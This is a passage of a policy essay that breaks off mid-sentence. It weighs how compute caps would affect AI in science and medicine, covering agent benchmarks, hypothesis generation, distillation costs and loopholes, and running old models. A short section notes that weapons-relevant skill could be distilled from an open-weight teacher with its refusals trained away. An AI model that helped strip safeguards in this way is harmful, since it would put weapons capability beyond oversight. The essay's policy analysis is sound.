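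Much of the technical skill in that project came from tools that a cap on general models might not affect. GPT-4o chose the tools, connected them and wrote the code. An experienced computational biologist could do that too, but many laboratories don't have one.

### Changing the base model

The co-scientist is designed to work with any model, but Gottweis and colleagues offer evidence only for Google's own models. Their preprint includes one open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1, but only as a comparison, run on its own outside the agent structure. No published test has run the co-scientist on a small or open-weight model and compared the hypotheses, so how much the system depends on scale has not been measured.

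The best available substitute is a test of a different agent, Biomni, which plans and runs analyses of biological data. *HeurekaBench* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026) tested it with seven base models. The 50 open-ended questions are based on findings from recent papers in *Nature* and *Cell* that measured gene activity in individual cells. One question is what changes in signalling proteins occur in ageing muscle. The agent gets the data and has to decide what to analyse. GPT-4o then scores the answer from 1 to 5 by comparing it, fact by fact, with the published finding. Its scores on a sample of 25 answers agreed closely with those of 11 human experts.

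The compute estimates in the table use the usual formula where the inputs are public.

| Base model in Biomni | Training compute (FLOP) | Open questions (1 to 5) | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | about 7e24 | 1.47 | 40% |
| MedGemma 27B | 2.3e24 | 1.53 | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.8e24 | 1.57 | 42% |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 1.68 | 18% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 4.8e24 or more | 1.85 | 46% |
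| gpt-oss-120b | 2e24 to 4e24, perhaps less | 2.08 | 42% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | undisclosed | 2.58 | 44% |

The base model clearly matters here. Replacing Qwen3-32B with Claude 4 Sonnet raised the score by 1.1 points, while three different agents that all ran on Claude differed by only 0.3 points on a subset of the questions. Little of the base model's effect shows up in the multiple-choice scores, where Claude did no better than the larger Qwen models.

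It is much less clear that training compute is what matters. Panigrahi and colleagues call the number of parameters crucial, because performance rose with size within the Qwen family. But going from 32 to 235 billion parameters added just 0.10 points, and the larger model, a mixture of experts, took less compute to train. Post-training for reasoning added 0.28 points. gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI designed for work as an agent, beat GPT-4o, an older model that was probably much more expensive to train. MedGemma's medical training didn't help it, perhaps because nobody had trained it to run long analyses.

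Claude may also have had an advantage. Panigrahi and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet to write code that checked each published finding, and kept only the findings this code could reproduce, with small corrections by people. The questions therefore lean towards analyses that Claude can program, and another model might have reproduced a different set.

Better software narrowed the gap for one model. The team added a critic, a second call to a language model that reviews the finished analysis and can send it back. This raised gpt-oss-120b's average score over three runs from 2.08 to 2.40, an improvement of 15%. The paper's abstract reports an improvement of up to 22%, but that figure comes from a single run. The same critic lowered the Qwen reasoning model's score from 1.85 to 1.73, mainly by making good answers worse. A critic that reviewed the plan before any analysis made both models worse.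 Because a structure that helps one base model can hurt another, the co-scientist's many rounds of review might not work as well on a weaker model.

All the models in this test exceed MIRI's limit of 1e24 FLOP, or very probably do, except gpt-oss-120b, which is close to it. *FIG-MAC* (2026) comes nearer to testing a model below the limit. Its system generates hypotheses using a text search and a graph that links ideas from different papers. One of its base models, Mixtral-8x7B, uses about 13 billion parameters per token, so it would exceed the limit only if its developer trained it on more than about 13 trillion tokens. The other is Qwen-Max, a larger commercial model.

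Without outside material, Mixtral working alone scored 0.175 on one of the paper's measures and Qwen-Max scored 0.215. With both the search and the graph, they scored 0.378 and 0.452. The weaker model with access to the literature thus did far better than the stronger one without it, though the stronger model kept its lead when both had access. Splitting the work among several agents improved the results further.

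*PublicAgent* (2025) also found that specialised agents help whatever the base model. With each of five models, removing the agent that analyses data made the system lose at least 76% of comparisons with the full version. But the system answered questions from public datasets, and neither paper's results were tested in a laboratory. Smith's tests of his DNA agent show that adding components around a model isn't always worthwhile.

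## Whether forming hypotheses across fields needs a broadly general model

One common argument for large general models in science is about breadth. It has four premises:

1. Many good hypotheses join facts from separate fields.
2. Joining them takes knowledge of both fields and a sense of which connections matter.
3. Only broadly trained general models have both.
4. Training such a model takes more compute than the cap allows.

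If all four hold, a cap would stop developers from building better systems for this kind of work. The first two are roughly right, but the third is too strong, and whether the fourth holds depends on the cap and on how much knowledge a model needs.

Decent evidence supports the first premise. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), Uzzi and colleagues looked at which journals 17.9 million papers cited together. Papers that drew mostly on familiar combinations but added a few unusual ones were about twice as likely as average to become highly cited. But many useful hypotheses stay within one field. For example, the AI co-scientist's explanation of how genes cross between bacterial species combined only facts about phages and bacteria.

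The second premise depends on both of its parts, because outside ideas aren't very useful unless something selects the relevant ones. Smith gave his DNA agent a partner that stepped in whenever progress stalled. The partner received an assumption to question and an inspiration from another discipline, such as how architects design buildings to survive the failure of one part. These prompts did no better than a plain control statement. The pairings were random, so the experiment provides little evidence about well-chosen analogies.

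### Links found without a general model

The best-known example of connecting two separate literatures is from 1986. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed that papers on Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers turn white and painful in the cold, described patients' blood as thick and their platelets as sticky. Papers on fish oil reported that it thinned the blood and made platelets less sticky. The two groups hardly cited each other. In *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, Swanson proposed that fish oil might help. A small trial in 1989 found that it delayed attacks in people with the primary form of the condition, but not in those whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease.

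The pattern is simple enough to automate. If one set of papers links A to B and another links B to C, a program can suggest a link between A and C. Swanson made his discovery himself, by reading and searching databases, though people sometimes attribute it to such a program. Gordon and Lindsay reproduced it in 1996 with software that counted words and phrases in article records, but they still used human judgment to decide which intermediate terms were worth following. Choosing those terms is the hard part, because a term like "blood" connects almost any drug to almost any disease.

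*A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) describes TxGNN, a neural network that learns some of that judgment from a graph. Each point in the graph is a drug, disease, gene or similar item, and each line is a known relation, such as "this drug acts on this protein". TxGNN learned from the graph which drugs treat which diseases, and it ranks drugs for 17,080 diseases, most of which have no approved treatment. When a disease has no known drug, the model uses what it learned about diseases with similar biology.

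To test this, the researchers hid all the treatments for some diseases and had the model predict them. It was 49% more accurate than the best of eight earlier methods. It can also show the chain of relations behind a suggestion, which a doctor can check. Many of its new suggestions matched drugs that doctors in a large hospital system were already prescribing off-label, which is encouraging but isn't evidence from a clinical trial.

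TxGNN contains no general language model, so it is a counterexample to the third premise. Its breadth came from people merging many databases into one graph. But it can only propose the kinds of link that the graph contains. It could not have suggested that a virus-like element borrows tails from the phages of other species, because the graph has no relation of that kind. This limit hardly matters for finding new uses for old drugs, which is one of the jobs people most want the AI co-scientist to do.

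### Predicting results with small models

A model might also show a sense of relevance by predicting how an experiment will turn out. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They took abstracts of recent neuroscience papers and wrote a second version of each with a different but plausible result. 171 neuroscientists picked the real abstract 63% of the time. General language models averaged 81%, with each model's choice being the version whose text it predicted better. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as far larger ones.

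The team then fine-tuned one of the small models, Mistral-7B, on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience writing to create BrainGPT, which gained about three more points. Mistral hasn't disclosed how many tokens it trained the base model on, but reaching MIRI's limit of 1e24 FLOP would have taken about 23 trillion, which is unlikely for a 2023 model.

BrainGPT began as a general model, so it doesn't show that breadth is unnecessary. A follow-up, *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (2024), comes closer. Luo, Sun and Love trained a model with 124 million parameters on the neuroscience papers alone, and it did about as well as the human experts. Each pass through that text takes about 1e18 FLOP, a millionth of MIRI's limit. But the general models with 7 billion parameters beat the small model by a wide margin, so either their size or their wider training helped.

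Choosing between two finished results is much easier than thinking of the experiment, because someone has already decided what to measure and the altered abstract narrows the possible answers to two. I expect a small model to fall further behind a large one when it has to come up with the question, but these tests don't measure that.

### Where size seems to matter

The strongest case for scale comes from C2S-Scale, a family of models from Yale and Google for studying individual cells. The developers turn a cell's gene activity into a "sentence" that lists its genes from most to least active, then train an ordinary language model on these sentences and biological text. *Scaling Large Language Models for Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis* (Rizvi, Levine and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance rose steadily with size across the tasks tested, in versions from 410 million to 27 billion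 parameters. The largest is built on Google's open-weight model Gemma 2.

The researchers used the model to look for drugs that would make tumours more visible to the immune system, but only where a weak immune signal was already present. Immune cells inspect the protein fragments that other cells display on their surface. Interferon, a signalling protein, increases this display, but many tumours have too little of it to have much effect. The model simulated the effects of more than 4,000 drugs with and without the weak signal, and the team looked for those that worked only with it. One was silmitasertib, which blocks an enzyme called CK2.

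Laboratory tests agreed with the prediction. In human neuroendocrine cells, a cell type missing from the training data, silmitasertib had no effect alone and low-dose interferon had a modest one. Together they raised the display of protein fragments by about 50%. Google's announcement, *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* (2025), says the smaller models could not work out this dependence on context and describes the ability as emerging only at scale.

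That claim matters here because MIRI's limit of 1e24 FLOP falls between the amounts of compute used to train the larger and smaller models. Google trained the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 13 trillion tokens, or about 2.1e24 FLOP, and the 9-billion version on 8 trillion, or about 4.3e23. If the smaller models really failed, the limit would have prevented the prediction. But the announcement gives no scores for them, so we don't know whether they missed badly or ranked silmitasertib just below the cut. Google also trained the 9-billion version differently, partly by having it imitate a larger model. And the laboratory confirmed a prediction from the largest model but didn't test what the smaller ones would have suggested instead.

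Language models' forecasts of social science experiments also improved as the models did. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 simulated how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and OpenAI's earlier models did worse. Those models differ from GPT-4 in training data and post-training as well as size, so this isn't a controlled test of scale.

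Specialised training can matter more than general ability. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues asked models which of two ideas for AI research had worked better. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on past comparisons and given access to the literature was right 77% of the time, while o3, a stronger reasoning model, did no better than chance even with the same access. GPT-4.1 is also a large model, so the study doesn't show whether a small one would have learned as much from the fine-tuning.

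### Ideas rated before and after testing

Most comparisons of machine-generated ideas only ask people whether the ideas look good. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) is a careful example. More than 100 researchers in natural language processing took part, some writing ideas and others rating them without knowing where they came from. The raters judged ideas from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to be more novel than those of the human experts. But of the 4,000 ideas the agent produced on a topic, only about 200 were distinct.

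The same group then randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out either an AI idea or a human one, and each spent over 100 hours on the project. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) reports that when reviewers judged the finished work, scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on novelty, excitement and effectiveness. The AI ideas lost their lead, and on several measures the human ideas scored higher.

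This should lower our confidence in any claim, for or against scale, that depends on ratings alone. *LiveIdeaBench*, a test that asks models for ideas from a single scientific keyword, found that Alibaba's QwQ-32B scored about as high on creativity as a version of Claude with much higher general ability. This is limited evidence in favor of small models, because other language models did the scoring and no one tested the ideas. I know of no study that generated hypotheses with a small and a large model from the same family, tested them all, and compared the results.

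### The enzyme dispute

Anthropic made the most publicised recent claim in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026). It said its agents had found a previously unknown enzyme system in the DNA of bacteriophages, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Parts of the system resemble CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

The agents searched a huge database for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* reports that nearly 950 agents running on Claude Mythos 5 worked for 21 hours, used over 210 million tokens, and narrowed about 3,500 candidates to 20. One agent, sent by another to check the DNA next to an unusual group of these enzymes, read the sequence as plain text and noticed a short motif that recurred at regular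 intervals. The prompt hadn't mentioned repeats. The agent measured the spacing, compared the pattern with known systems and the literature, and wrote a report for the scientists.

The system, which Anthropic calls ART, consists of the enzyme, a neighbouring gene of unknown function, and the array of repeats. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and claims only that Claude was apparently the first to recognise key features of the system around it, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Cells make short RNAs from the array, as they do from CRISPR arrays. But ART lacks the genes for CRISPR's cutting proteins, its repeats are several times further apart, and nobody has shown that the enzyme is active. The preprint hadn't been peer reviewed when Anthropic announced it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,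 said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had found the same systems, which it calls jumbotrons, but had not yet published the work. He told elDiarioAR, in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, that the group had identified and characterised the sequences in 2022 and that their resemblance to CRISPR is false. He classes them as retrons, known systems in which an enzyme makes DNA from an RNA template.

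Mestre had also used Claude heavily in the work. It had access to drafts of his thesis and, through extensions, to his group's Google Drive and Slack messages, according to Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026). He suspects either that information about his work reached the model through training, or that Anthropic's scientists knew more and guided the search more closely than the announcement suggests. In *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News, he says that he finds the second explanation more plausible and that he can't prove Anthropic took his work. Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

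Either explanation would weaken the case for breadth. If the model had learned from Mestre's drafts, its finding was partly recall. If experts had chosen a promising area, they supplied much of the judgment about what was relevant. Mestre also told the Turkish news agency Anadolu, in an interview carried by Sabah, that the task was narrow and that experts had already computed the dataset. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that AI is better at finding a needle in a haystack than at an "imaginative breakthrough". He noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

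Even if Anthropic's account is entirely correct, the finding came from one fairly small area of biology. The best evidence in it that breadth helped is that the agent stopped to look at something it hadn't been asked about, and knew enough about CRISPR to see why it was interesting. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thinks the agent's use of its own judgment about what was interesting is a real change from analysing a dataset on request. A smaller model might have noticed too, but nobody has published a rerun with one. A rerun would need little compute, since processing 210 million tokens takes only about 4e20 FLOP even if Mythos 5 uses a trillion weights for every token.

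### Broad models below the cap

A small model can be broad, although the fourth premise treats breadth and compute as nearly the same thing. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which was trained with a tenth of the compute MIRI would allow, can discuss both fish oil and circulation. But it lacks detailed knowledge, as its poor score on obscure factual questions showed.

This is a serious handicap for generating hypotheses, which often depend on a fact that few people know. Searching the literature helps, as it did when Mixtral generated hypotheses, but the model still has to identify a distant field as worth searching. In Swanson's case the intermediate terms were ordinary ones like blood viscosity, and any model that could describe Raynaud's could have searched for them. A small model might never propose a connection that depends on an obscure mechanism.

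The fourth premise has little support for now under Aguirre's limit of 1e27 FLOP. GPT-4, Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are all broad models that predate his statement that no system had reached the limit. Only the newest models, such as Mythos 5, might exceed it. Under MIRI's limit, a developer could still train a broad model, but it would store fewer facts. Researchers could also keep adapting existing broad models. Training the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on a billion tokens of cell data takes about 1.6e20 FLOP, far too little to need permission under the draft treaty.

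### A modest model directing narrow tools

Aguirre's Keep the Future Human proposes getting breadth from composite systems instead of a very powerful general model. In these systems, AI models and ordinary software work together in ways that people can follow. Some parts may be black boxes, but none would be close to general human-level AI. Only the whole system would be both highly general and highly capable, and people would keep it under strict control. For drug discovery, a modest language model might read the literature and send queries to TxGNN and AlphaFold, and a biologist would decide what to test.

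The existing evidence supports the division of labour better than it supports the modest model. In *agents in biology*, Luebbert describes asking several research agents to collect virus sequences from a public database. Even the strongest agents weren't consistently accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% once her team gave them gget virus, a program that always handles the same request in the same way. But the agents only had to retrieve the data they were asked for, and a scientist forming a hypothesis doesn't yet know what to retrieve.

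GeneGPT is older and used a weaker model, OpenAI's Codex. Ren and colleagues describe how its developers gave Codex written instructions and worked examples for querying genetic databases. GeneGPT averaged 0.83 on a set of genetics questions, while ChatGPT without the tools scored 0.12. Codex descends from GPT-3, which took about 3e23 FLOP to train, though OpenAI hasn't published the training compute for the version GeneGPT used. So a model well short of the frontier can direct narrow tools when the questions are clear. The Coscientist system of 2023 (unrelated to Google's) did more open-ended work, searching the web, reading equipment manuals, writing code and running chemistry experiments. Its planner was GPT-4, which took about 20 times as much compute to train as MIRI's limit allows.

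A small planner would probably need a fixed procedure, and Ren and colleagues point out that such planners can't easily adapt to kinds of problems their templates don't cover. This makes them poorly suited to research that crosses fields. A scientist could take over at those points, as Aguirre wants, but would then have to supply the unexpected connection.

The two proposals would also treat composite systems differently. MIRI's draft limits each training run, so a team could legally combine ten models of 9e23 FLOP each. Aguirre's rule adds up all the compute behind an output, although ten such models would still total less than a hundredth of his limit. Keep the Future Human also asks for more than a person in the loop. To the extent that a system acts by itself, it would need a numerical guarantee, which gives the probability that it will do something it shouldn't, with a justification.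 Engineers can provide this for aircraft parts, but nobody yet knows how to calculate that probability for a language model that chooses which tools to run, even a small one.

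## Distilling a large model into a specialist below the cap

Many of the small models described so far learned partly from larger ones. Google trained Gemma 3, the base of MedGemma, to match a larger model's predictions. MedPsy learned from Baichuan-M3's answers, and the 8-billion-parameter model in ThetaEvolve learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Distillation is therefore an obvious way to keep some of a frontier model's medical or scientific skill in a model that a cap allows. It takes little compute, and MIRI's draft treaty would leave a lot of room for it, but under Aguirre's counting rule it offers no way around the cap.

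### How to make a student

Suppose a group of hospitals wants a small model that advises on drug doses for patients with kidney disease. The work goes roughly like this:

1. The team picks a teacher that is good at the subject and a small base model to be the student.
2. It collects questions from real practice, or has the teacher write them. It sets some real cases aside for the final test.
3. The teacher answers the questions. The team records the answers, the reasoning that led to them, or the probability the teacher gave to each possible next token.
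4. A program or a group of experts removes bad answers. Software can check a dose calculation, but a pharmacist has to judge whether the drug was a sensible choice.
5. The team trains the student on what remains.
6. It tests the student on the cases it set aside, using answers from specialists or from what happened to the patients. If the teacher had supplied those answers too, a student that copied all its mistakes would get a perfect score.

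This recipe trains the student only on text the teacher would write, so when the student later makes a mistake of its own, it has to continue from a position its training never covered. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores them token by token, so the student also learns what to do after its own mistakes.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Training a student model on the teacher's recorded answers is ordinary fine-tuning. The teacher's probabilities for each next word contain more information than the answers alone. For example, the teacher might give "liver" a probability of 0.7, "lungs" 0.2 and "kidneys" 0.1 as the next word after "Methotrexate can damage the". If the next word in the training text is "lungs", ordinary training pushes the student towards "lungs" and away from the other two, although all three are reasonable. Training on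 the teacher's probabilities instead pushes the student to match all of them.

The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is:

loss = −Σ p_T(w) × log p_S(w)

Here p_T(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, p_S(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. If the student's probabilities for the three words are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss is 0.89. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.80 when the student matches the teacher exactly. It becomes large when the student gives almost no probability to a word that is likely under the teacher's distribution.

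*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) gives a general version of this loss with two more settings. A "temperature" can flatten the teacher's and student's probabilities so that unlikely tokens matter more, and a weight can mix this loss with the ordinary one. The team, mostly at Apple, got its best students with no flattening, and using the teacher's probabilities alone worked about as well as the best mixture.

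### What it costs

Fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter student on 10 billion tokens takes 6 × 27 billion × 10 billion ≈ 1.6e21 FLOP, about a sixth of the level at which MIRI's draft requires permission. The 16 H100s that anyone could own without monitoring would finish the run in a little over a day at the speed the drafters assume.

The teacher only runs inference, which takes two operations per active parameter for each token. DeepSeek-R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so generating 10 billion tokens takes about 7.4e20 FLOP. If the filter keeps only one answer in five, the teacher must generate 50 billion tokens to keep 10 billion, which takes 3.7e21 FLOP and brings the total to 5.3e21.

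On-policy distillation can take even less compute. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) reports between 16 and 37 GPU-hours of student training for three versions of the method. Even on H100s at full speed, 37 GPU-hours is only about 1.3e20 FLOP. This excludes the reinforcement learning used to prepare the teacher, which would count under Aguirre's rule.

### The same student under two sets of rules

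The distilled student model used in ThetaEvolve, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, is a good test case. Its base is Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which took about 1.7e24 FLOP to train. Its teacher is an updated version of DeepSeek-R1, for which Scher and colleagues cite about 4e24 FLOP. The table is based on the assumptions that DeepSeek trained the student on 10 billion tokens of the teacher's output, and that both the base and the teacher existed before MIRI's agreement took effect.

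| Component | Compute (FLOP) | Keep the Future Human | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the base | 1.7e24 | counts | doesn't count |
| Training the teacher | about 4e24 | counts | doesn't count |
| Writing the answers | 7.4e20 | counts | doesn't count |
| Tuning the student | 4.8e20 | counts | counts |
| Total | | about 5.7e24 | 4.8e20 |

The two totals differ by a factor of about 12,000. My guess at the number of tokens hardly matters, because MIRI's draft would require permission for the tuning only at about 200 billion tokens and ban it only at about 2 trillion.

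Aguirre's total is also well within his limits, and slightly more than half the reporting threshold. But it could easily be too low. If Alibaba had used a model as large as Qwen2.5-72B to write some of Qwen3's training text, that model's 8e24 FLOP would count too, and Alibaba would have to report the student.

Under the rule in Keep the Future Human, a student model distilled from a teacher above 1e27 FLOP would itself be above the cap, however small it was. The compute count stops where a person has significantly changed the input, so doctors could in principle reset it to zero by rewriting the teacher's answers. But rewriting ten billion tokens, or about 7.5 billion words, would take about 3,750 years of full-time work at 1,000 words an hour, so this is feasible only for a small set of examples.

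MIRI's draft treats the same student more leniently because running a finished teacher doesn't count as training. Its definitions don't mention distillation. If the base model is new, its developer has to keep pretraining under 1e24 FLOP, which for a 27-billion-parameter model means stopping at about 6 trillion tokens.

What counts as a training run becomes unclear when developers use distillation for pretraining itself. Training an 8-billion-parameter student on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2e23 FLOP, which is legal. If a teacher with 37 billion active parameters supplies probabilities for all those tokens, it uses another 1.1e24 FLOP. An inspector could reasonably count a teacher running alongside the student as part of the run, which would put the run over the limit. The developer could respond by computing and storing the probabilities beforehand. MIRI acknowledges that counting FLOP still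 involves technical ambiguities.

Article VIII restricts training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds", and a strict technical body could read that as covering some distillation. Another article allows only approved techniques in any run above 1e22 FLOP. A kidney-dosing specialist model that took 1.6e21 FLOP to tune would fall below that limit. It would probably avoid the Article VIII restriction too, since the draft encourages research on medical applications.

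### Closing the loophole

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), which MIRI cites on these ambiguities, examines the compute thresholds in American and European law. It describes a company that trains a model above a threshold, never releases it, and sells only a student model distilled from it that falls below the threshold. In early 2025, neither the EU AI Act nor the American executive order on AI, since rescinded, addressed this case.

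They suggest two remedies. A regulator could apply the rules to any student model whose teacher is above the threshold, which for a single teacher works much like Aguirre's rule. Or it could lower the threshold about tenfold for distilled models. With MIRI's cap, this would limit distilled models to 1e23 FLOP, and Gemma 3 4B would only just fit.

A tenfold reduction in compute seems too high. That estimate rests mainly on students being up to ten times smaller than their teachers, which doesn't show that they perform as well. In a better comparison from the same paper, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones using 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction.

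### How close students get

Busbridge and colleagues ran the largest controlled study of distillation they knew of, with students and teachers from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They measured how well each student predicted ordinary English web text. Several of their findings bear on caps:

- Only the quality of the teacher's own predictions mattered to the student. A small teacher trained for a long time was as useful as a larger one that predicted equally well.
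- A better teacher helped up to a point and then made the student worse. The student apparently couldn't follow a teacher too far ahead of it, so a small medical model may learn more from a middling teacher than from the newest frontier model.
- With enough training of its own, a student did at least as well by learning directly from text.
- When the teacher's training counted towards the budget, distillation never beat ordinary training for a student of a given size.

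The last finding fits Aguirre's cap closely, because his rule always counts the teacher's compute. A developer with a fixed total would get a better small model by training it directly, at least by this measure. Distillation helps most in the opposite situation, which MIRI's draft creates: old teachers don't count, and only the student's compute is limited. But the experiments did not directly test medical advice, and a model can get better at predicting web text without giving better advice.

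There is less evidence for medicine. MedPsy-4B's average score across seven exams is about 94% of its teacher's, but these are familiar tasks, and its training included practice questions for at least one of them. Distilled models do worse on less familiar material. Gemma 3 4B, also distilled from a larger model, was good at mathematics but could answer very few questions about obscure facts. Its teacher's scores aren't public, so we can't tell how much of this weakness came from distillation and how much was already in the teacher.

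A developer can partly address this by choosing which questions the large model answers. At 2,000 tokens per answer, 10 billion tokens is 5 million answers, or nearly 300 for each of the 17,080 diseases in TxGNN's graph. It is unclear whether a small network would remember them. Pistillo and Villalobos cite research suggesting that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities a model already has, and they propose ignoring fine-tuning that uses less than 15% of the original training compute. Tuning Gemma 3 27B on 10 billion tokens would use 0.07% of its original training compute.

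A student model also inherits its teacher's mistakes. Busbridge and colleagues warn that a teacher's bias passes to the student even when the text used for distillation is unbiased. If the teacher recommends an outdated dose, the student probably will too, and using the teacher to check the student's answers won't reveal the error. Experts can catch it, but only in the answers they read.

### Passing the teacher

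Some students in the Apple study predicted text better than their teachers. A more dependable way to surpass a teacher is to add an evaluator, so that the student can try things the teacher never did and learn from the ones that work. Pistillo and Villalobos describe an older experiment of this kind, called kickstarting, in which agents learned from expert teachers and from their own successes. The agents needed about a tenth as many steps to match an agent trained from scratch, and they went on to beat its final performance by 42%.

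Because Lean evaluated its proofs, AlphaProof's small network could learn even from problems that Gemini had mistranslated. ThetaEvolve's student also had an evaluator when it set its records, but nobody ran its teacher in the same system for comparison.

MIRI's limit on post-training leaves room for small models to train on their own outputs. An 8-billion-parameter student could write and learn from about 1.5 trillion tokens before reaching the limit of 1e23 FLOP. But medicine is short of evaluators to grade those outputs. A program can check arithmetic and drug interactions, but no program can quickly tell whether a treatment plan was right for a frail patient with three other diseases.

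### When there are no new teachers

Under Aguirre's cap, teacher models could keep improving for some time. A teacher trained with 9.9e26 FLOP would leave 1e25 FLOP for the student and its data, which is more than any of the medical models we compared earlier used.

Under MIRI's proposed agreement, the supply of much better teachers would end when the agreement took effect. The law that Busbridge and colleagues fitted to their results implies that a student given ever more parameters and text approaches its teacher's level but doesn't pass it. MedPsy-4B already scores close to its teacher on the exams it was tested on. The teachers' knowledge would also go out of date. A model trained in 2026 can't teach a student about a drug approved in 2031, though the student could look it up.

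Developers might get better training data from older teacher models by running them for longer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that spending 100 to 1,000 times more compute on running a model can usually replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. A team could have DeepSeek-R1 work on each question at great length, keep the best answer, and train a student to give that answer directly. At 1,000 times the usual compute, generating 10 billion tokens of finished answers would take 7.4e23 FLOP, or about nine days on a thousand H100s at the speed MIRI's drafters assume. MIRI's draft wouldn't count this compute as training. The method would help most with mathematics and code, where a program can pick out the best answer, and least with facts the teacher never learned.

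### Dangerous skills in small models

The opposing worry is that distillation works too well. Busbridge and colleagues note that small, capable models make it cheaper for bad actors to reach their goals, such as spreading targeted misinformation. Weapons are a more serious case. MIRI reports that AI companies can no longer rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Someone could try to distil that ability into a model that runs on a laptop, where no company's safeguards would apply.

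MIRI's draft treaty would do little to directly stop developers from distilling a large model into a small specialist. A distillation run below 1e22 FLOP needs no approval, and the technical body can require tests only of models from declared training runs. The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, and a small student model is very unlikely to be superintelligent. Aguirre's rule would add the teacher's compute to the student's total, but an inspector who has only the student's weights may not be able to tell which model was the teacher.

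Small models handle obscure facts and practical judgment badly, which offers some protection because making a weapon probably depends on both. But treating a rare disease depends on them too. If distillation preserves most of a frontier model's medical skill, it would probably preserve a good part of the dangerous skill as well, unless the teacher refuses to answer dangerous questions or the developer leaves them out. A hospital would leave them out, but someone who wanted a weapon would include them and could use an open-weight teacher with its refusals trained away.

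## Keeping or licensing models above the cap for science and medicine

A hospital that can't get what it needs from a small model might still be able to use a large one, either a model trained before the cap or a new one trained under a special licence. Old models carry less risk because people have used them for years and know roughly what they can do, but their knowledge goes out of date. A new model would be current, but training it means building the kind of system the cap is meant to prevent.

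### Running models that already exist

MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using existing models, but that permission makes sense only if governments sign early. Scher and colleagues wrote the draft for a world in which no existing model could cause a catastrophe just by running. Once such a model exists, they argue, governments would also have to control its use, which would take more invasive measures than the draft contains. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company already offers its Mythos models only to vetted organisations, because people could misuse them for cyberattacks or dangerous weapons. A treaty signed a few years from now might let doctors keep using models from 2025 but not the best ones from 2026.

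Aguirre's cap applies to use from the start. Under the rules in Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, nobody could run a model above 1e27 FLOP, regardless of its age or how many patients depended on it. If an agency later lowered the limit to 1e26, every hospital using a model the size of Grok-3 would have to switch it off, whereas lowering MIRI's limit would only stop new training.

With the metered chips that Aguirre suggests, a regulator could turn off a dangerous model by refusing to renew its permission to run. A hospital would need some protection against a lapse caused by a legal dispute or a clerical error.

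Legal permission to use a model doesn't guarantee that it will stay available, either. Many of the best models for medicine are closed, so only their developers can run them, and MIRI's article on training doesn't require developers to keep offering old models. A company that can't train successors has good reason to go on selling its existing models. But it could still go bankrupt, so a government that wanted to rely on old models would be wise to make developers deposit a copy of the weights with a public body.

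### What goes out of date, and what updates can repair

A model frozen in late 2019 would contain no information about COVID-19. Outdated facts may cause more trouble than missing ones. For decades, many doctors recommended daily low-dose aspirin to healthy older people to prevent a first heart attack. Since 2022, the US Preventive Services Task Force has advised against starting it at 60 or over. The training data of a model frozen before the change would contain far more text in favour of aspirin than against it.

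Retrieval fixes much of this. Software can look up every drug on a patient's list before the model receives the question, so the model can take account of drugs that weren't in its training data. It can also use a new research tool by following instructions in its prompt, as the older model in GeneGPT did with genetic databases. As with rare diseases, retrieval works less well when nothing in the record suggests what to look up. The model may also answer from its training even when the retrieved text contradicts it. No large medical model is ten years old yet, so the size of these problems is a guess.

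Permitted post-training can add new knowledge to the weights themselves, and it needs surprisingly little compute. PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, gains roughly 1.5 million records a year. If the full papers average 8,000 tokens, that is 12 billion tokens of new text. Training on all of it once takes:

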